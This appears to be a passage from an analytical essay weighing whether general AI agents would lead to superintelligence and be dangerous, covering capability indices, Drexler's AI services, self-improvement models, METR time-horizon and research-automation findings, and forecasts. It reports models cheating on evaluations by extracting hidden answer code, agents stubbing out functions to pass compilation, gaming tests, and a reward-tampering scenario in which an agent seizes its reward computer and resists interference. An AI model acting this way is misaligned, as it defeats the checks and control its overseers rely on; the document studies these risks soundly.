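If agents had succeeded in all four fields that the previous section covered, Laplace's rule of succession would put the probability of success in a fifth at 5/6, or 83%. Counting programming and chemical planning as successes, and clinics and trading as failures, gives 3/6, or 50%. Neither figure deserves much trust, because the rule assumes that the fields resemble a random sample, but companies went first to fields where written records are plentiful and mistakes show up quickly.

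The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a wider sample, combining results from 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability. Epoch AI designed it to compare models over periods long enough for individual tests to become too easy. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a model ranks as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark ranks as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. Because each ranking depends on the other, Epoch AI estimates both at once, using a statistical procedure from educational testing that can compare students who took different tests.

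In its simplest form the model is

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark climb as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The procedure looks for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still receive comparable values, provided that other models link the tests they took.

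GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the index at its release in March 2023, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The index has no natural zero, so a score that is a third higher does not mean that Astra is a third more capable. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* explains that the scale is set by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, on its medium setting, at 150. The 41-point rise from GPT-4 to Astra is about twice the distance between those two models. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, it would raise the expected score from 19% to 94%.

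The method assumes one scale from the start, so the existence of a single score isn't a discovery. The score should be judged by how well it predicts a model's results on different tests. Even a good fit needn't mean that models have one underlying ability. Among schoolchildren, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Similarly, AI scores may rise together because newer models have had more computing power, more data and more practice on every kind of test.

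A shared cause of that sort is enough for premise 2. If the same investment improves a model's performance in law, biology and programming at once, developers don't have to solve each field separately to build a general agent. By contrast, the improvements engineers made to Deep Blue's chess helped with nothing else.

The index still has the usual weaknesses of benchmarks. It covers only work that someone has turned into a scored test, and some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. The paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also uses the method to forecast capabilities and look for sudden accelerations. Epoch AI calls the work an early attempt at combining benchmarks.

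AI capabilities also remain uneven, most obviously when AI models and humans are measured on the same scale. Some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for AI models, so no single number can describe their difficulty for both. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* therefore measures capability on four axes instead of one. It also cites an Epoch AI analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, as a sign that scores vary along more than one dimension even among AI models.

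A model could therefore outscore every human on the index and still fail at something most people find easy. This matters for premise 2 because real jobs mix many kinds of task. If an agent can handle 95% of all kinds of task, and each job involves 20 kinds drawn at random, the agent could do the whole job in only about 36% of cases (0.95^20). In the rest, a person would have to do at least one kind of task.

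### General capability without a general agent

AI could cover nearly every task without anyone building a general agent. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gives the fullest account of this possibility, which it calls Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. He thinks earlier writers were wrong to imagine advanced AI as a mind with aims of its own. In his view, people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and each of these is a service that delivers a limited result with limited time and resources.

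Drexler's main example is translation. A superhuman translator might need a deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry to handle a difficult text. It would use this knowledge to turn one text into another and then stop. Gathering resources or extending its own operation would not help with the translation. He concludes that a system with very broad knowledge can still have a narrow task.

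In Drexler's model, the whole collection of services is general, and it includes the service of developing new ones. In his EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, he summarised this by saying that the C in CAIS "does the work of the G in AGI". If a customer wants something that no existing service can do, development services interpret the request, suggest designs, and build and test the new system, with people guiding the work.

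Such a collection needs a way to match each request to the right service. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as points in a space with a great many dimensions, and services as tiles that each cover a region of it. Software would convert every request and every service into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that similar things lie close together. A common measure of closeness is the cosine similarity,

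cos θ = (q · k)/(|q| |k|),

where q is the vector for the request and k is the vector for a service. The value is 1 if they point the same way. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, two random vectors typically score within about 0.03 of zero, so even a score of 0.3 is a strong sign of a match. The system would send each request to the nearest suitable service, or to a development service if nothing was near. Online shops already match searches to products in this way.

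Drexler gives two main reasons to expect specialised services. The first is that specialisation makes learning and work more efficient. A company gains little by merging the daily tasks of its chemists and its accountants, and he expects the same of AI. Even a single network may divide its work among specialised parts. In a translation system from 2017, thousands of small subnetworks came to specialise in different features of language, though no one had assigned those features to them.

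Drexler's other reason is that developers would have little incentive to build a general agent that improved itself. Such an agent would need all the services' abilities and the means of developing new ones, so it would be harder to build and test. He sees nothing useful it could offer that the services could not. Separate services can also compete with one another and check one another's work.

Drexler accepts that this world would have risks. Advanced services could help criminals, produce addictive media, and make general agents easier to build. He sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he expects somebody to build general agents eventually unless others prevent it. He disagrees with premise 2 about whether general agents are necessary and what comes first. He hopes that powerful security services will already exist to contain general agents when they arrive.

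### What people built after 2019

The most common reply to Drexler is that users want agents. Translation software that stops after each text suits its customers, but a company with a broken program wants software that will find the fault and keep trying until the tests pass. Drexler accepted that people would want AI that plans and acts in the world. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his work, includes the question of when people would want agents in its list of subjects he says little about.

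Slate Star Codex's 2019 *Book Review* raised more technical doubts. Some problems, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from, so a system might need the common sense that people draw from thousands of other fields. Drexler answered that broad reasoning can itself be a service. Another doubt was that agents might be easier to train than services, for instance through practice in simulated worlds. If choosing what to look at or read next is part of thinking well, agency may also be hard to separate from intelligence.

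Events have supported the critics on the question of demand. A comment under the online post *AGI isn't just a technology* recalls that in June 2020 it took someone only a few weeks to connect OpenAI's language model to a command line and try to make it autonomous. Companies later gave their models access to the web and the ability to run code, because models that could act were more useful. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers the same commercial explanation and also claims that training AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent. The site campaigns against building superintelligence, but the growth of coding agents supports at least the commercial part of its case.

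Drexler's expectation that AI systems would be narrow has also held up poorly. He called generality "a challenge, not a default" and found it hard to imagine one system generalising across the full range of human knowledge. Slate Star Codex likewise saw no reason to write a single AI that both translated languages and played Go. Today one frontier model can translate, write programs, explain tax law and play a board game tolerably, because developers trained it on very varied material.

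Many of these models do divide their work internally. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. However, its parts were trained together, and nobody can extract a chemistry section to sell as a separate service.

A defender of Drexler could point out that most of an agent's competence still comes from a base model that learned largely by predicting text, and that the agent is a thin layer on top. This supports his view that intelligence doesn't require an agent, but it also weakens his hope that people would leave agency out, because such a layer is easy to add.

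Drexler was right about other things. *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), in Import AI, the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, credits him with foreseeing that powerful AI would first arrive as many interacting services and not as one inscrutable agent. Claude Science and the port of Bun both divided the work among several agents, some of which checked the others. But Drexler wanted checks by diverse, independently developed systems, which are less likely than copies of one model to share a fault or to collude.

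Most agents still do bounded tasks that people set for them. Drexler's model of AI services includes such agents, so their popularity doesn't refute it. Demand for agents with broad, open-ended goals would be much stronger evidence against it.

Drexler expected organisations to give AI control of fast tactical decisions but to keep control of strategic ones, where people have time to compare proposals. The 2024 survey of British financial firms, which found very little full autonomy, fits this. The software company with the overloaded reviewers fits less well, because nobody there chose to give up control. Bounded services remain a practical way to sell and supervise AI, but the models behind them are far more general than he expected.

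### Revenue, incentives and company plans

Today's agents may also lead to general ones by making them worth building. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) argues that the more tasks people can delegate to general AI systems, the stronger their incentive to create such systems. He reasons that nobody can list every situation an agent might meet and say what to do in each, so it takes less effort to state an aim and let the system find a method. A car owner does the same when he asks a mechanic to fix an odd noise.

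If Thompson is right, Drexler overlooked the work that general agents would save their customers. A customer with a hundred narrow services must choose among them, instruct each one and combine the results. Drexler's model allows for a coordinating service that would do this, but a customer who gave it broad aims might not be able to tell it from a general agent.

Thompson presents the incentive as background to a model of how a superintelligence would treat people, and doesn't test it. He supports it with the stated plans of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and with figures for private investment in AI, which grew from $5 billion in 2013 to about $150 billion in 2024. These totals don't show how much of the money went into making systems more general, or whether income from coding agents pays for broader models, as the economic sense of "precursor" requires. That link is plausible, since Anthropic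 and OpenAI both sell coding agents and train frontier models, but accounts showing where the income went would be better evidence.

The economic sense of "precursor" is also very loose. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 with money that came mostly from advertising, so by this standard a search engine was a precursor of AlphaFold. Demand also cannot make something feasible. Governments and investors have wanted cheap fusion power for decades and still do not have it. Revenue from today's agents will probably bring general agents sooner if they are technically possible, but if some obstacle prevents them, the same money might produce only better tools for programmers.

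OpenAI's own scale of progress puts agents third of five levels, but the scale is a plan and can't show that agents lead to the levels above them. It is sometimes cited as though it settled the order in which AI will develop. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the company had shown its staff the five levels: chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems, agents that can act for a user over several days, "innovators" that help with invention, and AI that can do the work of an entire organisation. OpenAI has since released products that broadly fit the first three, which is some evidence that it can carry out its plans.

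### Whether AGI is a scientific concept

Premise 2 would fail in all four senses if the idea of a general artificial intelligence were incoherent. Milton Mueller, an internet governance scholar at Georgia Tech, takes roughly this position in *Artificial General Intelligence* (*Journal of Cyber Policy*, 2025). He argues that AGI is an unscientific construct that distorts and distracts from the governance of digital technology. His case rests on three alleged fallacies, which he first set out in a paper that the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper* (2024) summarises.

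Mueller first rejects the idea that a machine could have a generalised intelligence like a person's. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites his earlier paper among eleven works that contest the concepts of intelligence and generality. The "no free lunch" theorems of the 1990s give a mathematical reason to doubt unlimited generality. They showed that every learning method does equally well when averaged over all conceivable problems, so none can be best at everything.

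Humans aren't general in that unlimited sense either, and premise 2 requires only a system that can do most kinds of cognitive work. Researchers can check this by listing the kinds and testing the system on each. Any threshold will be partly arbitrary, like the legal age of adulthood, but the change it marks is still real. Mueller's objection is much stronger against people who predict AGI by a certain year without saying what test it would have to pass.

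The second alleged fallacy is anthropomorphism, the habit of crediting machines with human goals, desires and a wish to survive. Drexler similarly objects to theories that model every advanced AI as a rational agent, yet he still expects AI services to reach superhuman levels across the whole range of tasks. A general agent needs goals only in the behavioural sense that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use. Mueller is right that nobody should infer a survival instinct from intelligence alone, but researchers can test whether a system acts to avoid shutdown without deciding whether it has desires.

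Finally, the Internet Governance Project lists a fallacy about the power of superior calculating intelligence. Mueller disputes the assumption that a machine that outthinks people would gain unlimited power over the physical world and institutions. Intelligence does differ from power, since even a brilliant chemistry agent needs a laboratory. Drexler also warns against confusing extraordinary capabilities with extraordinary powers. But this objection bears on premise 4, since an agent could be fully general and have very little power. Serious harm also doesn't require unlimited power, as the flash crash of 2010 showed.

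## Whether general agents would lead to superintelligence

Premise 3 is that superintelligence would follow if somebody built a general agent that does most cognitive work about as well as people do. AI research is cognitive work too, so the agent could take part in it. Most people who accept premise 3 expect the rest to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. This process depends more on skill at AI research than on generality, so an agent that was excellent at AI research but bad at tax law could start it.

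### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

I. J. Good's 1965 argument starts from a machine better than people at every intellectual activity. Such a machine would by definition design better machines than people can, but the intelligence explosion that Good predicted doesn't follow from this. Each machine could design a better successor, but by a smaller margin each time. If the first improvement is worth one unit, the next half a unit, the next a quarter, and so on, the total never reaches two units. The argument also doesn't cover how a general agent would lead to the machine Good started from.

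The philosopher David Chalmers addressed both gaps in *The Singularity* (2010). He used "AI" for systems of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for systems more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for systems at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises.

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.

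Each is conditional on nothing intervening, such as a war or a decision to stop. One of Chalmers's reasons for the first is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should eventually produce it too.

Whether the second premise holds depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce a superhuman child. Training neural networks looks much more extendible, because more computing power and better algorithms have kept producing more capable networks for over a decade.

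Chalmers's third premise depends on what he calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a system that is 10% more intelligent is also 10% better at design, the gains compound. If it is only 5% better, each gain is about half the previous one and improvement levels off. Which of these is true is an empirical question, because it depends on how much progress a given amount of research produces.

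### A model of self-improvement

Researchers who model AI progress usually express this with a single number, r. Let S be the quality of AI software, on a scale where doubling S doubles the research that AI can do on the same hardware. Let E be all the research effort spent so far. Then r is the number of doublings of S that come with each doubling of E, or

S = E^r.

Doubling S means multiplying E by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. If AI does all the research, it also works twice as fast after each doubling. Each doubling therefore takes

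2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. The table starts from a first doubling of six months.

| | r = 1.3 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 5.1 months | 6 months | 8.1 months |
| Third doubling | 4.4 months | 6 months | 10.9 months |
| Ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | 32 months | 5 years | nearly 27 years |

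Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Even at 0.7, progress never stops, so a low r delays superintelligence but doesn't rule it out. At 1.3, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within about 41 months. That is impossible, so something the model leaves out must slow progress before then.

Computing power is the most likely constraint. Researchers test ideas by training models, and better software doesn't increase the number of chips they train on. Suppose that doubling the supply of AI researchers, with the same chips, raises research output by a factor of only 2^α. Each doubling of quality then takes 2^(1/r − α) times as long as the last, and progress speeds up only if r is greater than 1/α. If α is ½, then even with an r of 1.3, successive doublings take 6, 7.2 and 8.7 months. The constraint could be even tighter. In the model of software production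 described earlier, an infinite supply of code raised output by only 26% when human effort stayed fixed.

Some omissions work in the other direction. More efficient training lets the same chips run more experiments, and companies keep buying chips. The model also treats r as constant, although easy improvements may run out, and assumes that AI does all the research from the first day. Davidson and Houlden (2025), at the research organisation Forethought, estimate that r is currently about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6 that includes both an explosion and a long slowdown.

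### Time horizons

An agent that loses its way after ten minutes can't run a research project, so researchers track the length of task that agents can complete. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the usual measure, the 50% time horizon. METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of software and reasoning tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to the results. In a simple form the curve is

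p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs, and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures difficulty in human working time, so a model with a horizon of 12 hours might finish such a task in minutes.

The time horizons of AI models have grown very quickly. According to METR's figures, listed in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), GPT-4 managed 4-minute tasks in March 2023, GPT-5 managed 3-hour tasks in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks in February 2026. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would grow from 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours in about 15 months.

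However, a laboratory cannot leave a model unsupervised if it fails half the time, and the horizon is much shorter when the model must succeed more often. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. A curve of the form above, drawn through both points, puts the 90% horizon at about 7 minutes.

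Recent values are also much less certain than the early ones. METR estimates a model's horizon from the tasks it can and can't do, but the best models now solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR's David Rein described the measurement as "extremely noisy," and Lee reports a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

Cheating makes the problem worse. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended so heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts that a single figure would have meant little.

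In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tasks as much longer and more open-ended than the old ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is a normal part of AI research, so the models' failure to design useful ones bears directly on whether agents could take over that research.

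The figures are lower still for everyday work inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 and 9 minutes respectively. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR measures tasks by the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and a specialist who knows the code can be up to ten times faster. Naam attributes the remaining factor of three or four to the messiness of real work. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous and impossible tasks, so it depends partly on his own assumptions.

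### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these percentages. Anthropic had earlier said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May, but that figure covers only writing code, while research and development also includes deciding what the code is for.

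OpenAI measures how often its agents finish research tasks on their own. Its November update, *Research acceleration*, reports that the success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Agents succeeded in 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), notes OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. According to iXBT, OpenAI's specialists also said that people had supplied most of the main ideas behind its latest models, although one specialist credited an agent with important suggestions.

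#### METR's investigation of Anthropic

These companies are describing their own products, so outside scrutiny is valuable. In May, METR (2026) objected that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report was weak evidence about automated research. Anthropic then let METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks. METR's findings, published on 5 November, are the best evidence so far that AI is accelerating its own development.

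The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. Its best guess was that AI accounted for around 80% of the current acceleration, though it warned that this estimate was uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). However, researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, and it rarely worked fully autonomously.

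Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He also agreed with many of METR's conclusions. METR itself cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Naam adds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to increased spending and other inputs.

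New methods can also speed up progress. Epoch AI found that capabilities began to improve faster on three of four measures when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Even if AI did double Anthropic's pace, r may still be below 1. A company that gives its researchers a powerful assistant for the first time will speed up whatever the value of r. In the model, an explosion occurs only if each improvement in AI produces a further speed-up, and one year of faster progress could be either a single jump or the start of a series.

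The staff's own estimates allow a rough calculation. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's pace only doubled. Taken at face value, these figures imply an α of about 0.28, so r would have to exceed 3.6 for research to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. METR rightly considers the productivity figure very weak evidence, since programmers in its earlier trial badly misjudged their own speed. If the model really made users 4 times as productive, r would have to exceed only 2.

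METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in computing power, data or ideas that would stop progress within 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the investigation. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads METR's report as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. He calls this a naive extrapolation, and it holds only if the acceleration continues as agents move from assisting researchers to replacing them.

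#### Research without human direction

Agents have done less well in experiments where they did replace researchers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who had written the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers. The team repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar result. Two cases are very few, but they fit OpenAI's report that agents are better at carrying out ideas than at finding them.

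The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR also tested agents on a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Over about two years, volunteers had made 82 improvements that cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. Six AI models then started from this highly optimised version, each with up to $10,000 to spend per run. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. By METR's very uncertain estimate, human contributors spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. On that estimate, agents were competitive on small budgets, but people got more for the money on larger ones.

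Economists ask whether the feedback is self-sustaining, meaning that AI's contribution to research would keep progress accelerating without a growing supply of people and chips from outside. Whitfill and Cunningham raised this question in a METR note in July 2026, and in September Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback was not yet strong enough. METR's later figures for Anthropic show a larger effect than many people had expected, but they don't show whether the feedback is self-sustaining, because Anthropic's spending kept growing throughout.

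### Forecasts

Forecasts of when AI will match people depend heavily on the wording of the question. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Answers to a question about every occupation put the 50% date at 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks. The survey predates most of the agents discussed in this section.

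People who extrapolate from company data expect much earlier dates. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, projected from Anthropic's figures that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it aims to build an automated AI researcher, and it has set a target of March 2028. That target shows only what OpenAI intends, and Todd's projection assumes that the last parts of research will be no harder to automate than the first.

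Past forecasts have both underestimated and overestimated AI progress. In 2022, forecasters with proven records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it achieved one in July 2025. In April 2025, a team led by Daniel Kokotajlo published the original *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI could by now complete programming tasks several months long. Naam calculates that this is more than 100 times the length of the tasks agents reliably do in real laboratories. AI has done well on benchmarks and in competitions sooner than cautious forecasters expected, but messy work has changed more slowly than enthusiasts hoped.

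### Objections about how far AI could go

Some critics doubt that superintelligence is possible, or at least that present methods could reach it. Sebastian Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) argues from the limits of prediction. Much of intelligence consists of predicting what will happen, and the quality of a prediction depends on the algorithm, the computing power and the data. A machine can rewrite its algorithm, but that doesn't give it more chips or the facts missing from its data. Once the algorithm is close to the best possible, further self-improvement gains almost nothing.

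Even a superintelligence would be limited in how well it could predict some events. No algorithm can predict fair coin tosses correctly more than half the time on average. In a chaotic system where small errors double every day, making measurements a thousand times more accurate extends a good forecast by only about ten days.

These limits may lie far above human ability, however. People forget most of what they read and can't hold a thousand research papers in mind at once, so better use of existing data might already take a system well past the best human scientist. Data also isn't scarce in some fields. AlphaZero generated its own by playing against itself, and a program that looks for mathematical proofs can check each attempt. Benthall's argument rules out unlimited intelligence, which premise 3 doesn't require. The argument is stronger in medicine and economics, where new facts come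 from slow experiments on people.

The computer scientist Cal Newport makes a simpler objection in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026): "We have no idea how to create such machines." He thinks superintelligence may be impossible, that many key innovations are missing in any case, and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. In his view, AI companies avoid this difficulty by assuming their models will find the missing innovations themselves.

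Nobody knows how to build superintelligence, which is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a year for it. This is weaker evidence that superintelligence can't happen, because AI researchers often find out what a method can do by trying it. For example, nobody described in advance how a network trained to predict text would learn to repair software. Newport's complaint about self-improvement is more serious, since people still supply most of the important ideas at OpenAI. But he dismisses the self-improvement argument as an old trope without discussing r or any measurement of AI's contribution to research. METR's findings on Anthropic appeared two months after his essay. To show that superintelligence won't happen, he would need to identify an obstacle that neither people nor AI could overcome.

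### Objections about how fast it would happen

Other critics accept that AI will keep improving but expect much slower progress. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that research has diminishing returns. His main evidence comes from computer chips, whose density doubled roughly every two years for decades. By the 2010s, keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If each improvement in AI is likewise harder to find than the last, self-improving machines may run into the same problem.

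The chip figures weaken the case for an intelligence explosion less than they seem to. Over about four decades, density doubled around 20 times while research effort doubled about four times. If cumulative effort grew at a similar rate, that corresponds to an r of about 5. The model already includes diminishing returns, with each doubling taking more effort than the last. An explosion requires only that the number of researchers grow faster than the problems get harder. The number of human researchers couldn't grow that fast, but the number of copies of an AI model might. The chip figures don't establish a high r for AI, however, because doubling the transistors on a chip doesn't double the amount of research done.

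Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is stronger. If a tenth of the research process can't go any faster, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast, however much the rest speeds up. That tenth could be time spent waiting for a training run or a new chip factory. Such obstacles would probably prevent a sudden explosion, but AI could still pass human ability over several decades, as it does in the slow column of the table.

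Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, divides the process into developing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products, with each stage having its own speed limit. Electric power was available for nearly 40 years before it raised productivity much, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

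They also think learning from real work is slow. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but that took more than two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people. Much of what organisations know is unwritten, so an agent may have to learn it separately in each workplace.

Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument that AI's impact will be slow would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. It therefore can't count against premise 3, which is about what AI can do, not how soon people adopt it. Adoption is also easiest in AI research, because the companies that make agents are the first to use them. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of agent time a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies better to abilities that AI could acquire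 only through practice in the outside world.

In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also call the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, and they doubt that many important tasks leave room for AI to surpass people as completely as it has in chess. Mathematics may be a counterexample. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem open since 1859. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, says that others have since verified it. But a human took part, and proofs are unusually easy to check, so success in mathematics doesn't show that AI could surpass people as thoroughly in law or politics.

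Dan Williams, a philosopher broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, points out that each of the enthusiasts' claims combines a view about the direction of change with one about its speed and scale. He accepts that AI is heading towards automated AI research and systems more capable than people. He doubts that this will happen within a few years, because predictions of the largest transformation in history should start with a low probability. But he knows of no conclusive argument against the faster view. He thinks the strongest sceptical arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence less powerful and more uneven, and social change more gradual than enthusiasts expect.

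Slow self-improvement could still produce superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive fields. But AI that stayed mediocre at judgement would never meet that definition, however quickly it improved at proofs and programs. METR's evaluation designs and the papers that Kirgis's reviewers rejected are therefore a better test of premise 3 than another doubling of the time horizon on tasks that a computer can mark.

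## Why a general or superintelligent agent might be dangerous

Premise 4 is that general agents, and any superintelligence they lead to, would be dangerous unless somebody finds a way to make them safe. It concerns danger from the agent itself, which would need aims that conflict with people's and the means to achieve them even if people resist. Competence alone is therefore not enough. A very capable agent that did exactly what its owner wanted could still help a terrorist, but the owner would then be the source of the danger.

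### How training can produce aims nobody intended

A misaligned system pursues aims different from those its developers or users intended. Misalignment is possible because a modern model's aims come from training rather than from code its developers write. Developers train the model to predict human text, then strengthen whatever behaviour scores well. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that both kinds of training can produce misaligned agents.

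Scoring requires something measurable, which is usually only a proxy for what people want. A programmer wants software that works, but a training program can only check whether it passes the tests. This gap appeared in a harmless form during the port of Bun, when agents had to produce code that compiled and sometimes replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders.

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. How much damage this does depends on the errors in the measure. Suppose that an agent searches for the option with the highest score, and that each score is the option's true quality plus an independent error of the same typical size, both following a bell curve. The top-scoring option out of a million will, on average, owe half its lead to error, but its true quality will still be excellent, about 3.4 standard deviations above average.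 The result is much worse if a few options have enormous errors, for example because they rewrite the tests. A more capable agent searches more widely, so it is more likely to find one of these options.

An agent can also learn the wrong aim when its score rewards the right one. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game in which it earned a reward only for collecting a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end anyway. Seeking the coin and seeking the end of the level had produced the same behaviour in training, so the score couldn't distinguish between the two aims.

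Imitation brings a different problem, because the people who wrote the training text had their own aims. Some lied, and nearly all wanted to stay alive. Bengio and colleagues point out that a prompt can lead a model to act like a particular kind of person, and that developers can't anticipate every prompt. Imitation also doesn't limit a model to human ability, since the model draws on the writing of millions of people and many copies of it can run at once. But human writing is also full of kindness and rules against harming others, so imitation alone gives more reason to expect an unpredictable agent than a consistently hostile one.

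The most extreme possibility Bengio and colleagues describe is reward tampering. A trainer can teach a bear cub tricks by rewarding it with fish, but a grown bear can take the fish. Likewise, an agent that understood how its rewards worked might seize control of the computer that issues them, and then try to stop anyone from interfering. Bengio and colleagues argue that this would be the best strategy for an agent that maximised reward over the long term.

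That argument depends on how much the agent values the distant future. Suppose it values each step 1% less than the one before, and a takeover would double its reward from step 1,000 onwards. This would raise the total value of its rewards by only about 0.004%, so even a small risk of failure would outweigh the gain. The argument also assumes that training on rewards produces an agent that wants rewards. The AI researcher Alex Turner disputed this in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), arguing that rewards strengthen certain behaviour in a model without necessarily becoming its goal.

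### Instrumental convergence

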